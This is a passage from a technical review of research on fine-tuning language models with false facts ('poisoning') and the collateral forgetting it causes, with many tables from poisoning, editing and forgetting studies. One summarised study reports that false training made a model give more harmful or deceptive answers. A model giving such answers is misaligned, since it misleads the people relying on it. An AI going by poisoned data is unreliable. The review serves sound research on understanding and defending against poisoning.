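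Experts don't correspond neatly to subjects either. *RouterInterp* (2026) suggests that each expert handles a scattered collection of very narrow topics, so changing an expert for one topic could disturb another that seems unrelated. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), however, cites evidence that experts in one Qwen model specialize in relations, such as countries and their capitals. This would separate facts about capitals from facts about birthplaces, but it wouldn't separate facts about different capitals.

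Facts also seem to depend on more than one expert. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) removed the experts that three models used most for capital cities, then scored how highly each model ranked the right answer, where 1 means it always came first. The information was much more concentrated in some models than in others. Removing the ten most-used experts lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.40 in the Qwen model and from 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE, but only from 1.0 to 0.93 in Mixtral.

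Mixture-of-experts models do forget. *SAME* (2026) identified two causes in models that handle both images and text and learn a series of tasks. The router began to send old inputs to the wrong experts, and the experts themselves changed. Freezing the experts and retraining the router on the first task did not remove all of the forgetting. All tokens pass through the same attention layers, which can also cause interference.

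### The conditions that survive

The basic conditions for interference still hold in transformers. Many facts depend on the same weights, a false answer can produce a large error, and fine-tuning usually doesn't repeat the old facts. The biggest difference is that nearly every old fact in the 1989 experiment was closely related to a new one, whereas in a language model most pairs of subjects barely overlap and a few overlap a lot. Interference should therefore cause selective damage rather than a collapse.

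Kaplan and colleagues tested this by varying the overlap deliberately. They taught a model 10,000 invented facts that assigned places to countries, and changed only the style of the place names. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, and two further sets were in between. Before any training, they measured the average cosine between the model's representations of the invented places and those of real cities. They then measured how far accuracy on real facts fell from its peak during training:

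| Type of name | Cosine with real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly identifier | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Mostly name-like | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million facts, the loss reached 39 points for name-like places but never exceeded 4 for random identifiers. A simple shortage of capacity should have caused similar losses in both cases. The order of the cosines is more informative than their size, because even random identifiers, which did little damage, had a cosine of 0.45 in the last layer.

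This is strong evidence that overlap still causes forgetting in a transformer, but it comes from thousands of new facts about invented places. Poisoning replaces one or a few facts that the model already knows, so the overlap between particular pairs of facts matters much more. An overlap of 0.11, the average for different subjects in the Llama model, would rarely change a confident answer, but an overlap like the one between the two iPhones easily could.

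## Which untargeted facts are damaged, and does overlap predict them?

If interference causes the collateral damage, a model should lose the facts that overlap most with the target, whether or not a person would connect them. Testing this requires measuring each fact's overlap with the target before the training and checking whether the model still gets the fact right afterwards. The largest study of collateral damage measured accuracy but not overlap. Several other studies measured overlap, but most edited models or taught them whole tasks instead of poisoning single facts.

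### One false answer in a graph of facts

Zhang and colleagues built a graph of 432,562 facts, each checked against Wikidata, a public database. The facts connect about 100,000 entities through 39 relations, such as the capital of a country or the developer of a game. They kept only questions with one main answer, so a changed answer would normally be wrong. They then replaced true answers with plausible false ones, such as Lyon for the capital of France.

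For each false fact, the researchers fine-tuned a model with LoRA on 150 differently worded questions about it, mixed with 500 questions on other subjects to limit side effects. They then retested the model, using exactly the same wording as before, on up to 30 facts it had known at each distance of one to five links from the false fact.

The flip rate was 36% across nearly 139,000 pairs of a false fact and a tested fact. It was 37.7% in a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, 52.4% in one with 9 billion, 33.6% in one with 27 billion and 21.3% in a Gemma model with 31 billion. These overall rates don't rise with model size, although Zhang and colleagues describe long-range damage as more persistent in larger models.

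The clearest figures on distance come from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They are the baseline for a test of popularity anchoring, a method of protecting well-connected facts:

| Links from the false fact | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% |
| 2 | 79.6% |
| 3 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 76.3% |
| 5 | 74.6% |

The paper doesn't explain why these rates are so much higher than the 52.4% it gives elsewhere for the same model, so the trend with distance is more informative than the rates themselves. Most of the decline comes between one link and two. The decline looks small partly because the rates are so close to 100%. Only 6.1% of facts one link from the target survived, compared with 25.4% of those five links away, so the more distant facts were about four times as likely to survive. Closeness to the target mattered, but the model still lost about three quarters of the facts five links away.

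Links are also a crude measure of how related two facts are. Any two facts with the answer "United States" are one link apart, even if one concerns a city and the other a games studio. *RippleBench* (2025), a tool for building tests of this kind, lets researchers replace graph distance with cosine similarity or another measure and compare how an intervention spreads along each.

### Was the whole model getting worse?

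Zhang and colleagues used 50 unrelated questions to check for a general collapse, but their paper gives no scores for them. This control therefore can't show whether the losses five links away are collateral damage or general degradation.

Another of their experiments is a partial substitute. They taught two of the models 100 false facts at once from a public benchmark, tested them only on facts that shared no entity with the false ones, and repeated this with a second benchmark. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 89.9% of the facts in one case and 89.7% in the other. The Gemma model lost 76.5% and 9.3%. A hundred false facts can do damage that one would not, so these figures don't show how a single false fact affects unrelated ones. But in the Qwen model, sharing no entity with the false facts gave almost no protection, which looks much more like general degradation than like damage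 to neighbours.

Interference could produce such a pattern if nearly all questions overlapped at the weights that the training changed. Zhang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices in the attention layers. These matrices help determine which earlier words a position draws on and what information it takes from them. Liu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both measured small overlaps in the feed-forward layers, but the vectors that enter attention may overlap far more. When Kaplan and colleagues averaged a model's internal vectors over all the tokens of a name, the averages for real cities and random identifiers were almost alike in the middle layers. Training that acts on such vectors could affect nearly every question.

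A model can also reduce its loss on a single false fact by becoming more inclined to give the false answer, such as "Lyon", to any question. This shortcut doesn't work for thousands of facts with different answers, which may be why Kaplan and colleagues' model learned almost none of its 8,000 new facts, and forgot little, when they trained only its attention layers. The 500 other questions in Zhang and colleagues' training data should have discouraged the shortcut, but the paper doesn't report which wrong answers the models gave, so we can't tell whether they did.

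### Facts with popular answers

Zhang and colleagues measure a fact's popularity by counting how many facts in the graph point to its answer. By this measure the United States is the most popular entity. The count correlates moderately with how often an entity's name appears in Wikipedia (0.41) and more weakly with views of its Wikipedia page (0.26).

In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, even when the false fact replaced a rare answer. The researchers also report that replacing a popular answer causes more errors in other facts, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect was clearest in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and noisier in the others. Even in that model's baseline runs, the average flip rate was higher after they replaced rare answers (85.1%) than popular ones (80.5%), though each average is based on only ten false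 facts.

The one-matrix memory suggests why popular answers might be vulnerable. In the worked example, a neighbour that shared the target's old answer flipped at a much lower overlap than one with a third answer. A target with a popular answer has more such neighbours, so poisoning it could do more damage than poisoning a target with a rare answer, even if its overlaps were no greater.

Zhang and colleagues don't test whether facts flip because they shared the target's old answer. To do so, they would need to compare flip rates between facts that shared that answer and facts that didn't, at equal overlap. Shared answers also can't be the full explanation, because few facts share a rare answer, yet facts with popular answers still flipped more often when the target had a rare one.

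Kaplan and colleagues also varied the answers in their experiment with a million invented places, using real countries, invented country-like names, or random labels. The type of answer affected the damage to real facts much less than the type of place name did. Across the three types of answer, the damage was 38 to 41 points when the places had realistic names and 4 points when they had random identifiers. The invented places had no old answers to overwrite, so this experiment couldn't test whether facts that share a target's old answer are at special risk.

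Popular answers may be easier to guess. "United States" is a good guess for the home of an unfamiliar company, so a model can answer correctly with little information about that company. Zhang and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model got it right once. Kaplan and colleagues asked each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt, which separated facts that their 1.5-billion-parameter model always got right from those it got right only sometimes. After training on new facts, accuracy fell by about 13 points on the first group and 21 on the second. Two larger models showed the same difference. Popular facts might flip more often because models are less confident in them to begin with, and only a comparison of popular and less popular facts at equal confidence could rule this out.

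### Similar names and shifts in attention

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models were confusing entities with similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps. They scored the spelling similarity of each pair of names from 0 to 1. The correlation between this score and whether the fact flipped was only 0.05. Among facts at the same distance from the same false fact, the average correlation was practically zero.

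Very similar names were the exception. Pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.8 had a flip rate of 63.5%, compared with about 35% for pairs below 0.4. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that names with similar endings can overlap strongly. But these very similar pairs made up only 0.8% of all pairs and about 1.4% of the flips.

These results rule out spelling as the main explanation, but they don't refute the first prediction. Nvidia and AMD are spelled very differently, but a model can still represent them similarly because they appear in similar contexts.

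The study's only look inside the models concerns attention. For facts one link away, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the last full-attention layer attended to the entity's name as the model began its answer, adjusted for the length of the name. They then calculated the average change after the training:

| Model | After replacing a popular answer | After replacing a rare answer |
|---|---|---|
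| Qwen, 2 billion parameters | 0.956 | 0.851 |
| Qwen, 9 billion parameters | 0.421 | 0.187 |
| Gemma, 31 billion parameters | 0.139 | 0.102 |

In all three models, attention changed more when training replaced a popular answer than when it replaced a rare one. Further from the false fact, the results were mixed. Two links away, for instance, the change in the smallest model was 0.476 for popular answers and 0.754 for rare ones. Because training caused these changes, they don't show how much the facts overlapped beforehand and can't test whether overlap predicts which facts flip.

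### Why was the damage greater than in the Nvidia study?

After Peng and colleagues poisoned facts about Nvidia, errors about AMD rose by about 15 percentage points, and errors about unrelated topics probably rose by less than 4. Flip rates of 36% to 94% are much higher, partly because a flip rate is normally higher than the rise in the error rate, but that can't explain a gap as large as the one between 4 points and 75%.

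The training was probably a bigger factor. Zhang and colleagues trained on 650 questions in batches of four for up to eight passes, or about 1,300 steps. Nearly a quarter of the questions had the same false answer. In the Nvidia example, Peng and colleagues used 200 poisoned samples, each of which surrounded the false detail with true statements.

The form of the training text matters too. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested with questions, so the words just before the answer were probably similar in both. Training on short questions could therefore have changed how the model begins any answer. Training on a passage that contains a false year would have less effect on how answers begin.

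The scoring also required the whole output to match the expected answer, allowing only for aliases, capital letters and punctuation. A model that first answered "Paris" and later answered with a full sentence about Paris would count as having lost the fact. If the training changed the style of the answers, flip rates would rise at every distance.

### Gradient similarity

The similarity of two facts' gradients is a better measure of their overlap than the similarity of their activity alone. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used it to study edits made with ROME and MEMIT. For each edited fact *x* and related fact *y*, they calculated

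GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇*P*(*a*ₓ | *q*ₓ), ∇*P*(*a*ᵧ | *q*ᵧ))

where *q* is a question, *a* is its answer before the edit and *P* is the probability that the model gives that answer.

They tested the models on RippleEdits, a benchmark of the further effects of edits. Some of its questions should get new answers after an edit. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the answer for his language should become Arabic. On these questions, gradient similarity correlated with the success of the change, with a coefficient of up to 0.85. The results formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and failed edits, so part of the correlation may only reflect whether the edit worked.

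The benchmark's other questions test for collateral damage, because their answers should stay the same. On these questions, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the answer's probability. This counts against the first prediction, but not decisively. ROME and MEMIT don't follow the gradient through the whole model, so gradient similarity may describe their side effects poorly.

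Qin and colleagues also found that gradient overlap can differ greatly from similarity in meaning. In a model trained on Chinese and English, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages were almost perpendicular, and an edit in one language carried over poorly to the other. But "DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "DiCaprio is not a citizen of" had very similar gradients, and after the edit the models completed both with "Syria".

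*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports a much stronger link between gradients and forgetting. It considers only questions whose gradients oppose those of the new training, and divides them into thirds by the strength of that opposition. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters forgot 137 MMLU questions in the most opposed third and only 4 in the least opposed. On a set of medical questions, the numbers were 113 and 37. Interference predicts this pattern, but the paper measured it in benchmark questions, not in the neighbours of a false fact.

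### Forecasting what a model will forget

Overlap would be most useful if it could identify the facts at risk before anyone retested them. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) tried to predict which examples language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters would forget. They corrected one mistake at a time and checked which of 3,600 examples from earlier training the model then got wrong.

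Some of the losses made no sense to a human reader. After a correction to a multiple-choice question about research methods, the model no longer recognized that two questions about losing weight quickly were duplicates. The output scores help explain why. On the research question, the correction lowered the scores for "not" and "duplicates" by 3.4 and 3.8, though neither word was a plausible answer there. On the question about duplicates, the score for "not" fell by only 0.26 and the score for "duplicates" by 0.40. This was enough to change the answer, because "duplicates" had led "not" by just 0.07 before the correction and trailed it by 0.07 afterward.

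Jin and Ren turned this into a forecast. They used the overlap between two examples in the model's last layer to estimate how much of the change in scores would carry over, and checked whether it was enough to change the answer. This is close to the rule for the one-matrix memory. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the new example and simply predicts that the model will forget whatever it often forgot after earlier corrections. They also trained a separate model to learn a measure of similarity from past cases of forgetting. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a forecast catches most of the forgotten examples with few false alarms:

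| Model | Weights trained | Overlap in last layer | Past forgetting | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0 | Last layer | 69.6 | 63.0 | 79.3 |
| BART0 | All | 43.3 | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5, 780 million parameters | Last layer | 68.4 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5, 780 million parameters | LoRA | 19.5 | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5, 780 million parameters | All | 12.7 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion parameters | Last layer | 59.0 | 63.6 | 65.9 |
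| FLAN-T5, 3 billion parameters | LoRA | 17.5 | 41.4 | 43.0 |

Overlap in the last layer was a good predictor when only that layer changed, beating the baseline in two of the three models. When training changed weights throughout the network, the same measure did far worse than the baseline. This fits the theory, which requires overlap at the weights that training changes, but makes the theory hard to use because poisoning by fine-tuning changes many layers. The learned similarity did better, although in the FLAN-T5 models it was often only a few points ahead of a forecast based on past forgetting.

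A follow-up is less favourable to overlap. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo models, whose training data are public, on 85 different tasks. After each one they measured how much worse the model had become at predicting about 142,000 documents from its earlier training. In the model with 1 billion parameters, they compared this forgetting with several kinds of similarity between the task and the document:

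| Measure | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Shared words | −0.05 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.02 |
| Product of the two gradients | 0.06 |
| Product of the document's gradient and the actual change in weights | 0.00 |

None of them was useful in practice. A much simpler description worked better. It gives each task one number for how much forgetting it causes and each document one number for how easily the model forgets it, then multiplies the two. This explained over half of the variation. So the models forgot largely the same documents whatever they learned, which is hard to reconcile with damage that depends mainly on overlap with the new material.

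Still, catastrophic interference also predicts that a fact with a small margin is easy to lose. Tasks made up of many varied examples may also disturb a model in similar ways, whereas a single false fact is far more specific. Forgetting was also less uniform across tasks in newer and more capable models. Three numbers for each task and document explained over 88% of the variation in forgetting in the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 65% in OLMo 2. As models improve, what they forget may therefore depend more on what they learn.

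### Accurate at first, wrong by the end

The result in the last row of that table is the most surprising, because this product is the standard first-order estimate of how a document's loss will change. Its failure suggests that fine-tuning moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, studied this problem, partly in a setting close to poisoning. They selected 64 true facts that a model knew, then trained it on 256 false facts about other subjects or, in other runs, on invented facts. For each true fact, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest rival. They changed the weights slightly in several directions, measured how each margin responded, and used the results to predict the effect of other small changes. In models with 0.6 to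 14 billion parameters, the correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.974 to 0.998.

Yet they used this method to make five forecasts of actual forgetting, which they registered in advance, and all five failed. In the smallest model, losing a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than the largest change they had checked the method on. By then, the margins no longer responded to changes in the weights as they had at the start.

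Su and Zhang could at least identify where such forecasts are unreliable. For each fact, they calculated *R*, a bound on how much the changing responses could shift the margin, and *a*, the margin's distance from a boundary near zero. Across 112 combinations of model, data and training settings, a simplified bound on the risk of forgetting failed for 34 facts, and *R* was at least as large as *a* for all 34. Most other facts with a large *R* survived, so comparing *R* with *a* can flag unreliable forecasts but can't predict which facts the model will lose. The comparison also requires a trial run of the training.

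These experiments used plain gradient descent. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the responses stopped scaling in proportion to the push after about ten steps. Zhang and colleagues trained with a variant of Adam for up to 1,300 steps, so even with a perfect measurement of overlap in the original model, they might not have been able to predict much about which facts would flip by the end.

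### When the representations themselves change

Overlap can change during training because the representations do. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in a transformer with two layers. They arranged 2,048 entities in three separate rings, each in a different random order, and trained the model on facts about which entities were near each other in each ring. The model's internal representations came to form rings too. The researchers then changed single facts, mostly with ROME, and measured the distortion:

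*R* = ‖*D*′ − *D*‖ / ‖*D*‖

*D* is a table of the distances between all pairs of entities inside the model before the edit, and *D*′ is the same table afterwards.

When Nishi and colleagues used edits to correct facts the model had learned wrongly, distortion was closely related to the loss of accuracy (*r*² = 0.905). This is by far the strongest relationship between a model's representations and damage in any of these studies, but they measured both after the edit, so distortion can't be used to predict the damage. It also doesn't single out particular neighbours. In one set of edits, accuracy fell by 75 to 77 points on all three rings, although only one contained the altered fact.

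The distance between the old answer and the new one did predict the damage. When the false answer was one place along the ring from the true one, accuracy on the ring facts that the edit was meant to protect fell by about 2 points. At two places it fell by 67, and at three or four by about 75. The researchers found a milder version of this effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using false statements about the order of the months. The further the false month was from the true one, the lower the model scored on a test of general reasoning.

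The one-matrix memory has the same property. If the key and the vectors for the old and new answers all have length 1, and the two answer vectors have a cosine of *s*, teaching the new answer requires a weight change of size √(2 − 2*s*). That is 1.41 for unrelated answers and 0.45 for answers with a cosine of 0.9. If models represent 1990 and 1993 similarly, changing Nvidia's founding year by three years should disturb facts about other companies less than changing it by fifty, even though Nvidia's overlap with those companies is the same.

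## Does the damage come from the falsehood or from the training?

If interference causes the collateral damage, training on a true statement to which the model assigns a low probability should do as much harm as training on an equally improbable false one. Testing this requires separating the effect of false content from the effect of any further training.

### Why one comparison isn't enough

Comparing a poisoned model with the untouched original gives the total change, but not its cause. A matched truthful control splits that change in two. If *A*₀ is the accuracy of the untouched model, *A*_C that of the truthful control and *A*_P that of the poisoned model, then

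*A*_P − *A*₀ = (*A*_C − *A*₀) + (*A*_P − *A*_C)

The first bracket is the effect of training on this kind of text, whether it is true or false. The second is the extra effect of the statements being false. Peng and colleagues measured only the total.

The first bracket can be large. In one of their smaller experiments, Tian and Rizoiu trained a Llama model on true statements about capitals. It answered all 12 factual questions correctly, but when asked to choose between options A and B, it repeated the same passage on all 768 prompts. A Gemma model trained on true statements did this on 271 prompts, while the Gemma model trained on false ones always gave a valid answer. Much of the repeated text came from background passages in the training data, which suggests overfitting. The Llama model trained on false capitals failed on 648 prompts, and anyone who had tested only that model might have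 blamed the false statements.

A truthful control produces a smaller error than the false facts do, because the model has little to correct when it trains on facts it already knows. The second bracket therefore combines the effect of falsehood with the effect of a larger error. The weights may also move further in one condition than in the other. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, and cites evidence that forgetting grows with that distance.

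### Most of the broad loss came from training alone

Tian and Rizoiu ran two matched comparisons on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In one, the text gave the capital of Spain as either Madrid or Beijing. In the other, it placed the spleen on either the left side of the body, which is correct, or the right. They then tested the models on all 14,042 MMLU questions:

| Model | Accuracy after training on Spain's capital | Accuracy after training on the spleen |
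|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 77.35% | 77.35% |
| Trained on true statements | 73.28% | 69.56% |
| Trained on false statements | 72.97% | 69.35% |

As with the capital, the false version of the spleen text did little extra damage. The model trained on it scored 8.0 points below the untouched model but only 0.21 points below its truthful control. In both cases, more than 90% of the loss also occurred when the model was trained on true statements.

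The anatomy results are especially informative because anatomy is the subject closest to the spleen. The untouched model answered 106 of the 135 anatomy questions correctly. The model trained on the spleen's true position answered 84 correctly, and the one trained on the false position answered 85. Training on true statements about the spleen therefore damaged anatomy performance about as much as training on false ones.

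Training a model on a fact it already knows can still do damage, because the training corrects the prediction of every word, not just the one that names the capital or the side of the body. Even when the fact is familiar, the model's weights change to fit the wording of the text.

Some of the damage also depended little on the topic. Of the questions the untouched model got right, 750 were missed by both capital models and 1,423 by both spleen models. If these losses were unrelated, about 98 questions would appear in both groups, but 440 did. Models apparently lose the answers to some questions easily, whatever they train on, as Jin and Ren found with documents from earlier training.

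These figures depend on how the test is run. When Tian and Rizoiu put five worked examples in each prompt, the untouched model scored 72.07%, the model trained on the true capital 73.24% and the one trained on the false capital 72.08%. The false-capital model was 1.16 points below the true-capital model, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Comparing it only with the untouched model would miss this difference. Some of the original loss may also reflect a bias toward particular answer letters. Without worked examples, training on the true capital raised the share of D answers from 24.2% to 40.6%.

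Results also varied a great deal between training runs. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital comparison twice with different random seeds. In one repeat the gap was again about 0.3 points, but in the other the truthful control dropped to 61.07% and the poisoned model scored 10.4 points higher. That larger gap doesn't mean that false statements help, because chance differences between training runs can affect the score far more than whether the text is true.

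MMLU is also a poor test of the altered facts. Only six of its questions mention the spleen. Two of those ask about the spleen's position, and the poisoned model got both right, even though it preferred the false position in all 12 of the researchers' own questions about it.

### A game that depends on the altered facts

Tian and Rizoiu devised a game called Guess the Capital to test the altered facts more thoroughly. A board shows eight cities, including a country's true capital and the false one from the poisoned text. The model answers seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the seven answers. The answers that fit one city differ from those that fit any other on four of the seven questions, so the rule can correct one mistake.

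For each target country, the researchers added 1,000 statements that named either the true capital or the false one. The wording, order and training schedule were otherwise the same. In the two smallest models, the false statements made up about 35% of the training text. When asked directly to choose between the two capitals, the poisoned models chose the false one at least 95.8% of the time.

The game gave a different picture. The last column below is the part of the lost accuracy that choices of the false capital don't account for:

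| Model | Accuracy after true statements | Accuracy after false statements | Rise in choices of the false capital | Rise in other wrong choices (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 56.5% | 34.4% | 14.4 points | 7.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88.7% | 85.1% | 4.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91.4% | 87.6% | 3.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.7% | 79.2% | 4.4 points | 1.1 points |
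| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.8% | 88.4% | 1.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.1% | 61.7% | 10.3 points | 16.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.4% | 96.1% | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 84.2% | 78.9% | 3.8 points | 1.5 points |

Training on false statements caused more wrong answers than training on true ones in all eight models. In six of them, most of the additional wrong answers were the false capital. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, most were other cities.

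When the rule picks a third city, the damage hasn't necessarily spread. If three of a model's answers fit Paris and four fit Berlin, another city may fit the mixture better than either. Tian and Rizoiu could check for this because some questions put the true and false capitals in the same group, so the right answer is the same whichever of the two the model has learned. In the smallest Qwen model, the damage was confined to the altered fact. After false training, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separated the two capitals, but rose slightly, from 73.1% to 76.2%, on questions that kept them together.

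Gemma was different. In a separate run with far fewer false statements, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 73.7% on questions that separated the capitals and from 89.3% to 70.2% on questions that didn't. Learning the wrong capital can't explain the second drop, so the model had become worse at answering this type of question.

Neither result shows damage to neighbouring facts, because the boards tested only countries whose capitals the researchers had targeted. But the game provides evidence that false training can damage more than the stored answer, including the model's ability to use information it has stored about a country.

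### How both results can hold

It may seem contradictory that false statements cost almost nothing extra on MMLU and up to 26 points in the game. The one-matrix memory shows why both can be true. Let *k* be the key for the question about Spain's capital, and let *v*_T and *v*_F be the vectors for the true and the false answer. Starting from the same weights, one step of training on the false answer differs from one step on the true answer by

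η(*v*_F − *v*_T)*k*ᵀ

The effect of this difference on another question, with the key *k*′, is

η(*k*·*k*′)(*v*_F − *v*_T)

If the keys for the training question and another question don't overlap, whether the training answer was true makes no difference to the other question. Most MMLU questions probably overlap very little with a question about Spain's capital. The overlap should be large for questions in the game, because each one names a target country and asks about its capital. Some changes, such as adjustments to the wording of the text, occur whether the training answers are true or false. These changes can lower the MMLU score, but they cancel out when the two kinds of training are compared.

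This explanation is only partly tested, because the two results come from different experiments. The MMLU comparisons each altered one fact, and all of them used Qwen3.5-9B, which lost only 3.3 points in the game. Tian and Rizoiu report no MMLU comparison for Gemma-2-9B, which lost the most. Gemma had trouble with questions that didn't separate the capitals, which suggests that a broader test might have found a larger effect of false statements in that model.

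### When true statements did the harm

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair the damage. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on text in which false capitals had replaced all the true ones for a set of countries, and then trained it on the true capitals. Afterwards it preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, slightly worse than picking one of the eight cities at random. A model trained only on true capitals before the same correction scored 88.4%.

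Before the correction, the poisoned models' accuracy in the game was between 81.1% and 93.5%, so most of the loss occurred while they were training on true statements. After the correction, they rarely chose the false capital, but their answers had become almost useless. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was right and to 49.0% of those for which it was wrong. Further training on other geography text did much less harm.

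The second prediction helps explain why the same true sentences affected the two models differently. The error is almost zero for a model that already gives the right capital, but large for a poisoned model that has learned a false one. But the size of the error can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier switch from true capitals to false ones should also have produced large errors, and the models could still play the game afterward. Perhaps switching back to true capitals disturbed something that the first switch had left intact, or perhaps the models could no longer connect a restored capital to a question in an unfamiliar form.

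The collapse may also be specific to this set-up. It occurred in all three runs, but they all used the same small model. The researchers dropped most of the other combinations of model and type of fact they tried, because even the clean models couldn't play the game well enough. In another experiment, the poisoned text kept some true statements alongside the false ones. Correction then lowered accuracy in the game only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and poisoning didn't consistently make the outcome worse.

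### Does it matter if the new fact contradicts an old one?

A false statement about a familiar fact contradicts something the model has learned, while a statement about an unfamiliar subject may not. The classic account predicts that this matters, because contradicting a confident answer takes more training, and so changes the weights more, even if the new answer is true. Suppose a model gives 1993 a probability of 0.90 as Nvidia's founding year and 1990 only 0.02. The difference between their scores has to change by about 3.8 before 1990 becomes the more likely answer. If the model gives each of 50 years a probability of 0.02 for an unknown company, the smallest increase in the score for 1990 makes it the most likely answer.

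Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) tested the effect of contradiction directly. They taught GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more that didn't conflict with them. The model still got about 93% of the original 2,000 right. They then taught it 1,000 facts that contradicted the second set. None of the contradicting facts concerned the original 2,000, but accuracy on those 2,000 fell to 18.2%. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

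This difference is much bigger than the one Tian and Rizoiu found on MMLU, but contradiction may not be the only cause. With full fine-tuning, the model also needed about twice as many training passes to learn the contradictory facts. The extra training can't be the full explanation, because contradictory facts were also far more destructive when Clemente and colleagues used LoRA with the same settings for both kinds of fact. Strangely, training on just ten contradictory facts left only 10.7% of the old facts intact, a smaller share than after training on 1,000 of them. The researchers didn't test ten non-contradictory facts, so it is unclear how much of this damage came from training intensively on so little text.

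Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, suggest that a good deal of the damage could come from the training. They used LoRA to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model true facts that it didn't know, then retested it on about 21,000 questions. Before training, it answered 2,732 of them correctly every time, whatever examples the prompt contained. After it learned one new fact, it always failed on 5 of those 2,732 questions. It always failed on 409 (15%) after learning ten facts and on 314 after learning 100.

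So training on ten true facts can do a lot of damage, and training on more facts doesn't necessarily do more. One reason may be that a few facts push the model towards the same few answers, while the effects of many varied facts partly cancel out. After learning ten facts, the model gave less than half as many different answers as before, and it named the French town of Alençon 9,393 times. It gave one of its overused answers for about 29% of the 409 facts it lost. The training was also aggressive, with a high learning rate. Pletenev and colleagues show that damage doesn't require falsehood, but they had no false versions of their facts for comparison, so they can't show whether falsehood would have made it worse. Kaplan and colleagues' model forgot little when they fine-tuned it only on facts it already knew, which suggests that novelty also matters.

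In an earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) measured how long a new fact survives in a model when it conflicts with existing knowledge. They wrote short passages that contradicted common knowledge, such as one about when mammals first appeared. For each, they also wrote a mundane version that used the same keywords sensibly and a scrambled version with the words in random order. They inserted these passages into the fine-tuning of Google's PaLM model, then continued training without them. The model still retained parts of the contradictory passages 10,000 steps later, but lost the mundane and scrambled ones much sooner. The contradictory passages also influenced more of its answers to unrelated questions.

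The scrambled text was also surprising but didn't last, so a passage seems to need some coherent content as well as a conflict for the model to remember it. Sun and colleagues also found that the weight changes from the contradictory passages were almost perpendicular to those from the rest of the fine-tuning, with a cosine of 0.003. This helps explain why later training didn't erase what the model learned from those passages. It also suggests that the passages did little harm to the fine-tuning task, but the researchers didn't test which older facts the model had lost.

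In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a false claim from that of its wording by training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on matched true and false accounts of single events, such as the result of the Brexit referendum. They checked general ability for two events, and MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the untouched model's whether the account was true or false. Training on one fact therefore does not always cause the much larger losses seen in Tian and Rizoiu's truthful controls. But the false accounts lowered the model's ability to follow instructions by five to eight points compared with the true ones, and they made it give more harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

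The size of the increase in harmful answers depended on what the model had learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model still represented the true version as true. The more strongly it did so while stating the false version, the more often it gave harmful answers. For 11 of the 12 facts tested, training on text that described a coherent world in which the false claim was true did less harm than training on text written by a model instructed to answer incorrectly. Both kinds of text taught the same falsehood, so falsehood alone can't account for the difference. These were changes in behaviour, though, not losses of other facts.

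Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that, for a model, a true update is like a false fact if it contradicts what the model learned before. Such an update would therefore be a better control than a familiar truth. When a country elects a new leader, researchers could teach one copy of an older model the new leader's name and another copy a false name to which the model originally gave the same low probability. If both copies lost the same neighbouring facts, the size of the error would be enough to explain the damage. If the copy taught the false name lost more, something else about the falsehood would have to contribute. None of these studies made that comparison.

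## Are the wrong answers overwritten memories or wrong generalizations?

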